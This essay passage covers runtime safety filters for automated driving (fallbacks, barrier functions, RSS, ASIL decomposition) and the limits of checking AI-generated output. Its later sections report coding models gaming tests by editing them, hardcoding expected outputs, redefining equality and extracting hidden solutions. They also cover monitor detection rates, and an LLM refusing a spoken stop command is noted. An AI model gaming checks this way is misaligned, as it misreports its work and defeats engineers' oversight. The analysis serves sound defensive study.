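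Engineers have to trust the fallback and the switch, but not the complex controller, so the fallback and switch should be simple enough to test thoroughly or prove correct. Slides from Purdue University give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

The switch has to act while the fallback can still prevent a collision. For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, and its filter runs every 0.1 s. The fallback needs 0.2 s to build up brake pressure and then slows the car at 6 m/s², so it needs 37.3 metres to stop. When the gap is 40 metres, the neural network outputs a command to hold the speed. After another 0.1 s the gap will be 38 metres, which is still enough for the fallback, so the switch accepts the command. In the next cycle the network outputs the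 same command. Holding the speed would now leave 36 metres, which is too short, so the switch rejects the command and the fallback brakes. The car stops 0.7 metres from the stationary vehicle.

The check works because it tests whether the fallback could still stop the car after the command, rather than whether the command causes a collision. If the system switched to the fallback only when a collision was imminent, it would be too late to prevent one.

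A fallback also has to bring the vehicle to a stop somewhere safe. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable on a city street but dangerous on a motorway at night. Steering to the hard shoulder is better there, but the fallback must then find the shoulder and check that it is free. These extra tasks complicate the simple controller and make its reliability harder to prove.

### Safe sets and the guarantee

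*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines these ideas mathematically. The state of the system, x, contains everything needed to predict its motion, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as collisions. A safe set contains only states from which some control strategy can avoid failure forever.

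A state can lie outside the failure set and still be unsafe. In the example above, the car has not hit the obstacle when it is 30 metres away, but its brakes can no longer prevent a collision.

Every filter in this framework has a fallback strategy, a monitor that checks whether a proposed command would leave the fallback able to keep the system safe, and an intervention that changes commands that fail this check. In their central theorem, Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start, the system remains safe whatever commands the task controller proposes, even if the controller is a neural network that outputs random numbers. Each accepted command leaves the fallback usable in the next cycle, so a safe command is always available.

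The guarantee covers only the stated failures and operating conditions. If engineers assume that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s² but an icy road allows less, the guarantee no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues therefore tie each guarantee to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system.

A useless safe set is easy to find. For example, a parked car in a static environment is safe as long as it never moves. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Ideally, the filter would use the largest possible safe set and intervene only when the next command would take the car out of it. But the general method for calculating that set requires exponentially more computation with each added variable, which limits it to systems with no more than six continuous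 variables, too few to model two cars on a road with curves.

Most practical filters therefore use a smaller safe set, or predict at each step what the fallback would do. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods built on such a fallback and compares them by the set of situations in which each filter remains inactive. This comparison is useful to a carmaker because a filter that intervenes less often with the same guarantee makes fewer unnecessary stops.

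### Control barrier functions

Switching between two controllers can cause jerky driving. If the neural network keeps driving the car towards the edge of the safe set, control alternates between the network and the fallback. A filter that uses a control barrier function can intervene more gently, changing the command only as much as safety requires.

The function, h, gives each state a number. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use it in an optimisation problem that the filter solves again at every step:

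u* = the u in U that minimises ½ ‖u − u_model‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the current state, for example the gap to the car ahead and the speed of one's own car.
- u is a possible command, such as an acceleration. U is the set of commands that the car can carry out.
- u_model is the command from the learned model, and u* is the command that the filter sends to the car.
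- ‖u − u_model‖ is the size of the change. The factor ½ only makes the calculation tidier.
- f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) how strongly a command affects it. Together, f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the state changes.
- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which expresses how h changes when each part of the state changes. The whole left side is therefore the rate at which h changes.
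- α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. It determines how quickly the car may approach the boundary.

The condition allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set, where h is large, but doesn't allow it to fall on the boundary, where h is zero, so the car can't cross the boundary. If the model's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v the speed of the following car and τ the minimum time gap. With τ = 1.5 s, the following car at 30 m/s has to stay at least 45 metres behind. The gap changes at the rate v_L − v, where v_L is the speed of the car ahead, and the speed changes at the rate u. If α(h) is 0.5h, the condition becomes:

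u ≤ (v_L − v + 0.5h) / 1.5

The table applies this to a car at 30 m/s whose model wants to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Gap | Speed of the car ahead | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 30 m/s | 15 | 5.0 m/s² | Accelerate at 1 m/s² |
| 50 m | 25 m/s | 5 | −1.7 m/s² | Brake at 1.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 30 m/s | −5 | −1.7 m/s² | Brake at 1.7 m/s² |
| 46 m | 10 m/s | 1 | −13 m/s² | None that the car can carry out |

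In the second row, the car is still inside the safe set but is closing in too fast. In the third row, it starts outside the set, perhaps because another driver has cut in, and the filter brings it back. Ames and colleagues consider this property important because noise and modelling errors can push a real system over the boundary.

In the last row, the optimisation has no solution although h is still positive, because an ordinary car can't brake at 13 m/s². This choice of h would be valid only for a car with unlimited brakes. One remedy in the paper is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the car started that manoeuvre now. This accounts for the brakes' real limits, but the filter needs a prediction of the manoeuvre and of how the result changes with the state.

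Solving the optimisation problem is fast once engineers have a valid h, but finding one is much harder. Hsu and colleagues note that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale badly to complex systems with several agents. Some teams train a neural network to learn h from data, but Hsu and colleagues warn that filters using a learned network to assess safety have no guarantee unless something else verifies the result.

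### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) accounts for the limits of the brakes from the start. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, which sells driver assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas. It is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but it can't prevent every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from crashing into it.

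For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS assumes a bad but reasonable case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model expects. The car behind accelerates during its response time, then brakes with at least a certain force until it stops. The minimum safe distance is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_lead)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a_acc during the response time, then brakes at no less than a_own. The front car brakes at no more than a_lead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

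Let both cars travel at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The calculation has four parts:

1. At its original speed, the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m during the response time.
2. The acceleration adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m.
3. The rear car is now travelling at 31 m/s and needs 31² / 8 = 120.1 m to stop.
4. The front car travels 30² / 16 = 56.25 m before it stops, which the formula subtracts.

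The safe distance is about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds of driving. When the gap is smaller than this, RSS allows the rear car its response time and then requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A runtime filter can enforce this rule on any driving model. If the gap is 40 metres and the model outputs a command to hold speed, the filter replaces that command with braking.

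*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. It proved that no collision occurs in the formal model and translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This is strong evidence that the mathematics is right. Whether the assumptions fit a particular road is a separate matter, and the result depends on them considerably:

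| Change to the example | Calculated safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The response time is 1 s | 103 m |
| The rear car can only brake at 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| A sensor reports the front car at 33 m/s instead of 30 | 67 m |

The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and an accident may follow. Assuming unlimited braking would avoid this, but the rear car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that means a gap of 135 metres, which other drivers would constantly fill. The team therefore wants regulators to set the assumed values. This is sensible, since a company that chose its own would have a commercial reason to prefer values that allow smoother driving.

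### When the car ahead is not detected

The last row of the table is more troubling than the others because the filter can't detect that its input is wrong. A 10% speed error makes the calculated distance 12 metres too short, and a missed vehicle has a much larger effect.

RSS calculates a separate limit on acceleration for every other road user and applies the strictest one. This keeps the calculation fast, but a vehicle that the sensors haven't detected contributes no limit. Suppose both cars are again travelling at 30 m/s and the gap is 40 metres, about half the safe distance. If the camera misses the car ahead and the driving model holds its speed, the filter has no gap to compare with the safe distance, so it accepts the command.

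If the undetected car now brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it 3.2 seconds later while travelling 25 m/s (91 km/h) faster. Every formula in the filter is correct and the software has no fault, but the filter accepted an unsafe command because its input showed an empty road.

Control barrier functions have the same weakness. *SEO* (2023), a framework for saving energy in neural controllers, includes a filter that corrects steering angles near an obstacle. The filter calculates its limits from other models' estimates of the distance and direction to the obstacle, so it will not correct the steering if those models miss the obstacle.

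Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing, with at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. They want the probability of a fatality to be no more than one in a billion per hour of driving, and calculate that testing a complete car against this target would take about 30 billion miles. They argue that with redundant subsystems, around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough.

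The saving comes from multiplying small probabilities. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if the second fails in 1% of the hours when the first fails, for example because heavy spray affects both, joint failures become about 300 times as frequent. A hundred thousand hours would contain about three failures of each subsystem, far too few to rule out such a link.

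Another approach requires evidence that the road is free instead of evidence that something is on it. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot is safe in an unmapped, static environment if it can always stop within the space its sensors have confirmed as free. A car at 30 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s² would need 128 metres of confirmed free road. If fog reduces this to 60 metres, the car has to slow to 20 m/s.

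The road no longer counts as free just because a camera missed a vehicle. But the proof assumes that the sensors never mark occupied space as free and that nothing moves into the free space later. Neither assumption is reliable in traffic, and requiring more certainty from the sensors will make the car brake for shadows and plastic bags.

### ASIL decomposition

A neural network that drives a car is hard to develop to ASIL D because nobody can trace each of its decisions back to a requirement. A company would prefer to give the network a lower rating and develop only the filter to ASIL D. This is called ASIL decomposition, and Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows it under certain conditions.

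Engineers decompose one safety requirement into two redundant ones and assign them to two parts of the system. An ASIL D requirement can become a pair rated C and A, B and B, or D and QM. The original rating stays in brackets, so QM(D) marks the QM part of a decomposed ASIL D requirement. Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

For a QM driving model beside an ASIL D checker, this means in practice that:

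- The checker can recognise every command that would violate the safety goal and bring the car to a safe state without the model's help.
- It can do so before the hazard occurs.
- A fault in the model's software can't disable the checker, for instance by overwriting its memory or using up its processor time.
- No single cause is likely to make both fail. Engineers have to look for such causes in a dependent failure analysis.

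Decomposition saves effort only on the model, because the checker's rating stays at D, and it doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures. Running the model on better hardware doesn't raise the model's own rating. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, run a neural network on an Infineon controller that complies with ASIL D. They point out that ISO 26262 covers the hardware and software that such a network runs on, but not failures caused by inadequate training data.

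Their network also shows how a checker can lose its independence. It estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, which replaces a physical sensor and saves cost and space. The motor controller needs this position to produce the right torque. If a steering motor used this network, and a checker for unrequested torque also took the rotor position from it, a wrong estimate could produce the wrong torque and make it look correct. The checker therefore needs its own measurement of the rotor position, even if it runs on a separate processor from the controller and comes from a separate team.

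A driving model and its checker can fail together if they share sensors or detection software. If both use the object list from one neural network, that network is part of the safety function, and engineers can't leave it rated QM. Giving the checker its own detection software removes that common cause of error but leaves others if the sensors are still shared. Low sun can blind a shared camera, and a bumper knocked out of place can misalign a shared radar. A checker with its own sensor of a different type is much better protected, but it costs more and can still miss a dark, low trailer that the driving model also misses.

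Even a complete ASIL decomposition may not cover a car that the camera fails to detect. If the camera misses the car without malfunctioning, the hazard falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. A project whose checker meets every ASIL D requirement can therefore still need separate evidence that the checker receives correct information about the road.

### A learned model and a rule-based stack in production

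NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have brought a design similar to Simplex to production cars. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, as two parallel stacks, a learned end-to-end model that handles the core driving and a conventional safety stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. However, a conventional stack that can follow traffic through a city is far more complex than a fallback that only brakes.

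The description is the company's own, and it supports a claim about the architecture, not about how well it works. An independent test of the complete car would help only partly. If the car finishes a route without a collision, the learned model may have driven well, or the second stack may have corrected it several times. To measure the filter's recall, testers would have to feed it unsafe commands and count how many it stops, much as engineers seed defects in requirements. They would also have to repeat the test with vehicles missing from the sensor data, since the filter is most likely to pass commands that are unsafe only because of a missed vehicle.

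### Spoken commands in Talk2Drive

Language models add another difficulty because their answers may arrive too late to check. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets people control a car by voice. In Talk2Drive, the program Whisper turns speech into text, a language model interprets the text, and a script carries out the chosen action.

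The team spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four language models. Ten commands were about motorways, ten about junctions and ten about parking. The table gives the time from speech to action, except for Gemini's mean, which covers only the language model.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 30 m/s in the mean delay | Same action as the keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
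| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 55 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 93 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 110 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s | 105.1 s | 525 m | 19 of 30 |

A three-second delay would be acceptable when changing the seat temperature, but in a lane change, the gap that the driver saw may have closed by then. The longest delay matters more than the mean, because a safety argument has to cover the slow cases too. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for use in cars. Their data don't support such a broad conclusion, since they measured one such model in one configuration and abandoned a second because it was too slow. A small model running in the car could have quite different delays, but even a low average would not replace a guaranteed upper limit.

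The last column measures how closely each model agrees with simple keyword rules, not correctness, and the rules can be wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models produced a lane change to the left. This counts as agreement, although nobody had asked for a lane change.

Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with the request. In another case, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but Whisper produced an empty transcript and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues stress that 30 commands can show that such failures exist but not how often they occur. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also very old, so its refusal is weak evidence about current models. The empty transcript is still relevant, because any system that acts on speech has to handle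 failed transcriptions.

The team then tried to build a safety argument for the hazard of delayed steering. One branch uses ISO 21448 to address delays caused by slow computation. Its controls are suitable computing hardware, a suitable model, and continuous testing and monitoring. The other branch addresses delays caused by value misalignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 describes as behaviour that departs from human values or from what people expect the system to do. Refusing to stop is one example. This branch's controls are choosing a suitable model, evaluating it, and putting guardrails around it.

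Neither branch of the argument holds, because most of the models were too slow for safe steering and the evaluation found repeated errors in the chosen actions. The argument also depends on a safety monitor, but the team marked that claim as incomplete because they found it unclear how one would operate.

Part of the missing monitor is easy to specify. It can discard any action that follows an empty transcription and cancel any command that arrives after a fixed deadline. For a lane change, it can recheck the neighbouring lane just before the car moves over, using current sensor data instead of data from three seconds earlier. A barrier function or RSS can supply the limits for that check.

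The refusal to stop needs a different safeguard, because a filter that only examines commands can't act when no command arrives. A timer could hand control to the fallback after a set delay, or a keyword detector could pass the word "stop" to a conventional controller without involving the language model. That controller still has to decide where to stop. A driver who says "Stop here please" in the middle lane of a motorway probably doesn't want the car to halt on the spot, which is what a fallback that only brakes would do.

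## What checking outputs cannot establish

A runtime filter can't brake for a car that the sensors have missed, even if all its formulas are right. Engineering filters have similar limits even when every rule works as intended. Five arguments explain these limits, and engineers can answer some much better than others.

### Omission

1. A filter has only the output and the references that engineers supply.
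2. The same output can be complete for one vehicle and incomplete for another.
3. So a check of the output alone can't establish that nothing is missing.

A hazard table might cover service brakes that act too late, too weakly or without a request. The table may be complete for a car with a mechanical handbrake, but for a car with an electric parking brake it omits the hazard of that brake engaging at speed. The text is the same in both cases, so a check based only on the table has to give the same verdict for both cars.

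The best reply is that engineers can supply references to check outputs against. They would find the missing parking brake by comparing the output with a list of the car's actuators, just as they can find a distance missing from a model's hazard description by comparing it with the original scenario. An independent hazard analysis can reveal more omissions, because it may contain hazards that nobody had put on a list.

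Comparing a model's list of hazards with one that engineers wrote without seeing it gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the model finds 40 hazards, the engineers find 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model found 24 of the engineers' 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But hazards that are obvious to engineers are usually obvious to a model too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The calculation also doesn't identify the missing hazards.

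Comparing a HARA with references can reveal some omissions, but it can't show that the HARA is complete, because the references may have omissions too. On this evidence, a project can claim only that its HARA covers a particular list and agrees with an independent analysis.

### Specification

A check compares an output with a stated rule, so a pass shows that the output follows that rule, not that the output is right. For example, code that implements the 0.6 s from AEB-112 passes whether or not 0.6 s is the right value.

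*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and alters their tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, a function counts certain numbers in a range. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A filter that relies on this test accepts only wrong programs.

The prompt told the models to follow the written task when it conflicted with the tests. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 still passed the altered tests in 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. In a variant with two contradictory tests, an option to stop and call a human lowered GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Both models are old now, but the option is easy to offer. It can expose a wrong rule only if the model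 has something to compare the rule with, which for AEB-112 means the parent requirement and the braking assumptions.

Validation in the vehicle is a stronger reply. If engineers drive the finished car at 50 km/h towards a dummy, the car hits it at about 35 km/h, whatever AEB-112 specifies. But by then other people have written code and tests based on the wrong number and have to redo them. Track tests also cover only a few speeds and surfaces, and the pass criterion can be wrong, for instance if it requires the car to stop only on dry roads.

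The argument therefore holds for every check, although a vehicle test depends on far fewer written assumptions than a comparison of two documents. It makes sense to compare safety-critical values with the safety goal early, as well as with the requirement directly above them.

### Composition

Some safety properties belong to a whole system. If individually acceptable changes can combine to make the system unsafe, a filter that checks each change separately can't establish that the system is safe.

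Suppose an emergency braking system must build up brake pressure within 300 ms of recording an image, and currently takes 280 ms. Four teams each use a language model to revise one component. The filter accepts any revision that adds no more than 10% to that component's time.

| Component | Before | After | Whole chain if only this component changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 60 ms | 66 ms | 286 ms |
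| Object detection | 110 ms | 121 ms | 291 ms |
| Braking decision | 40 ms | 44 ms | 284 ms |
| Brake controller | 70 ms | 77 ms | 287 ms |
| All four | 280 ms | 308 ms | – |

Each change passes, even if the filter tests it in an otherwise unchanged car, because only the combined version exceeds the limit. If the design has no margin beyond 300 ms, a car at 50 km/h travels another 11 cm before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at about 5 km/h. Waiting times can make the delay longer. If the decision software runs every 40 ms, a detected object that reaches it just after a run starts waits almost 40 ms for the next run, and this wait doesn't appear in any component's own running time.

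For timing, engineers can prevent the problem by setting limits that add up to the total. Limits of 64 ms for the camera, 118 ms for detection, 43 ms for the decision and 75 ms for the brake controller, including waits, add up to 300 ms. All four changes in the table would then fail. This method works because times add up, so it doesn't help when two functions send opposite commands to the same steering motor.

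*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software parts that work separately fail when combined. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features without adding new requirements. One generated database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had created.

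The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The programs weren't for vehicles, but separately written functions that have to share data are common in cars.

The reply to this argument is to test the whole system after each change. These tests have to run on the merged version, since each of the four changes above passes without the other three. Engineers also have to choose which interactions to test, because 20 functions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Giving the generator the combined tests isn't a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues did so, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on a compiler task grew by 25 points.

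A filter that checks outputs one at a time cannot establish that they are safe in combination. Engineers can address this problem well for quantities they can add up, such as time and memory, but less completely for interactions that nobody thought to test.

### Undecidability

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as "never requests braking on a clear road", but not properties of its text, such as "contains no loops".

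Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. Whether code is safe is such a property, and an automatic filter is an algorithm, so no filter can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe.

The proof assumes that a perfect checker for the braking property exists. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P disconnected from the brakes and requests braking on a clear road once P has finished. The new program breaks the rule if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

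However, the theorem doesn't prevent a checker from being right about particular programs. For example, Frama-C can prove that the small braking function from AEB-112 meets its contract. Engineers can also restrict the language so that more programs are easy to analyse. The MISRA C guidelines forbid recursion, where a function calls itself. Setting a maximum number of passes through a loop also guarantees that the loop ends, as long as each pass does. A filter can then reject any code it can't show to be safe, including code it can't decide about.

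An analyser that examines a function alone may raise false alarms. For example, it may flag a division by the closing speed although the calling code rules out zero. AUMOVIO's checker similarly flagged functions without a pointer check even if the calling function had already made it.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A vehicle's control unit has a fixed amount, so software could in principle examine every possible state of the unit. But a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

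Undecidability is the weakest of the five objections in practice. It rules out a filter that checks every possible program without false alarms or missed defects, but no carmaker needs such a filter. It also has little bearing on hazard analyses, which are hard to check because nobody has a formal definition of a correct hazard analysis.

### Selection

1. Every practical filter accepts some faulty outputs.
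2. A generator that tries again after each rejection continues until something passes.
3. So repeated attempts search for the filter's blind spots, and a test on single outputs understates how often the process as a whole accepts a faulty one.

Suppose a model can't solve a task, so all its attempts are faulty, and each has a 5% chance of passing the filter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 attempts, the chance is about 92%.

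For tasks that the model can sometimes solve, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that an attempt passes at all. The probability of ending up with a correct output after N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a/s, the share of passing attempts that are correct. More attempts can't raise it above that ceiling.

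The effect on a project depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks. For example, a project might have 100 tasks, with the model right 60% of the time on 50 of them and never right on the other 50. The filter accepts all correct outputs and 5% of faulty ones, and the process stops at the first output that passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct outputs accepted | Faulty outputs accepted | Faulty share of accepted outputs |
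|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 3.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 45.7 | 8.7 | 16% |
| 10 | 48.4 | 21.7 | 31% |

Going from three attempts to ten adds fewer than three correct outputs and 13 faulty ones. The easy tasks are nearly all finished after three attempts, so most outputs that pass the check later come from tasks the model can't do. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reached a similar result with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. When they assigned a penalty to faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. If the penalty for a faulty program is larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model can be zero.

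The 5% is plausible for code, but it depends on the generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems and found that the share of wrong programs the standard tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. The two results are compatible because weaker models write many more wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and all correct programs pass, then at these acceptance rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

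The assumption of independent attempts is less realistic. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average maths problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 61%, because it failed almost every time on about a third of the problems. Faults may similarly repeat across attempts. If the 5% comes from one task in 20 whose faults always pass the filter, the risk is still 5% after ten attempts. Error messages raise the risk, because they help the model change exactly what the filter rejected.

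### Models that pass tests without doing the task

Coding models do find such blind spots. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, some models edited the tests, against the instructions in the prompt. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

Zhao and colleagues describe a case where selecting programs by their test scores made the result worse. An agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose a later version that contained a table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden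 ones. A generated braking function could pass its unit tests in the same way, by storing the right answer for each tested distance and speed.

Newer models still have this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on its software tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and evidently did not block this unfavourable finding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of the length of task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts.

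It is unclear whether better models cheat more. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91% on a set of programming tasks under standard conditions and 82% under stricter ones, and concluded that newer models game tests far more often. It found smaller gaps for GPT models, and its own model had the largest gap on another benchmark. In *SpecBench*, however, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two studies measure different things, since most failures in *SpecBench* came from parts that didn't work together and deliberate exploits were rare. A stronger model can therefore build better systems and also be better at finding a leaked answer.

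### Defences against repeated attempts

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against cheating. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored legitimate performance and stopped the models from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways. Hidden tests may add little if a good reviewer is already in place. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at catching unambiguous cheating, and that hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

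The hidden check has to be inaccessible to the generator, preferably on a separate machine, because GPT-5.6 Sol extracted solutions that were merely concealed. It should also run only once, after the ordinary filter has accepted an output. If one in five faulty outputs that reach the hidden check passes it, the 40% risk from ten attempts falls to 8%. A task that fails the hidden check should go to an engineer, because another round of attempts would give faulty outputs more chances to pass both checks.

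Limiting the number of submissions lowers the pass rate only slightly. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the rate of cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

The filter's log should include the rejected attempts, because they help engineers judge how far to trust the accepted one. In the example with 100 tasks, 10% of outputs accepted at the first attempt are faulty, compared with 77% of those accepted at the fifth. An engineer who receives only the final output can't tell at which attempt it was accepted.

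For teams that let a model retry automatically, selection is the most urgent of the five arguments. A miss rate measured on single outputs doesn't apply to automatic retries, so the team has to run seeded tests on the complete loop, with the project's own limit on attempts.

### Measures before and after the output

No output check can settle these questions alone, so a project also needs measures at other points in development. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about such measures. Only one of them, an architect of driver assistance systems, comes from the car industry, and the study describes what organisations do but doesn't measure whether it works.

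Better inputs prevent some errors. Giving a model the parent requirement, the current signal list and the braking assumptions leaves it fewer details to fill in. A defence architect in the study keeps factual data in a conventional system and uses the language model only to interpret it, because the facts have to be right even if the wording varies.

AI output is easier to check when the task is narrower. In the driver assistance architect's organisation, AI has little authority over the system architecture, more over individual components, and a growing role in restructuring modules. A consultant for underwater vehicles described a customer who wanted to start an entire mission by pressing a button. The consultant's team would have to break that request into about 250 parts and take each one seriously.

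The same consultant described engineers who gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle left its course after the third obstacle, and its emergency shutdown had to stop it. The account is second-hand and doesn't involve AI-written code, but it supports testing the whole system each time its tasks are extended.

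The driver assistance architect is working towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and says that the field lacks methods to demonstrate it. He therefore plans to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases. Field monitoring can contribute evidence, but counting failures is slow. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year covers 30 million hours annually. At the target rate, the fleet would have about one failure every three years, and at ten times that rate it would have three a year, each of which could injure someone.

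It is therefore better to monitor more frequent events. If the cars record the time to collision whenever emergency braking starts, values around 0.6 s would show the fault in AEB-112 after a few activations, possibly before anyone dies. Bosch and colleagues likewise found that trust based on measured outcomes works poorly when failures are silent or when a single failure is catastrophic.

Finally, one named engineer should answer for each decision to use an output in an ASIL-rated work product. Human review is the usual practice among the organisations in the study, but when the reviewers are an unnamed group, each member can easily rely on the others. The log should record the engineer's name beside the evidence for the decision. The engineer also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to review. At ten minutes per requirement, 200 approvals take 33 hours, so someone who signs that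 many in a day hasn't reviewed them.

Several interviewees also worry that people who let AI do their thinking lose the ability to judge its results. For example, an engineer who has never calculated a braking distance by hand may well sign off on AEB-112 without being able to judge whether it is right.
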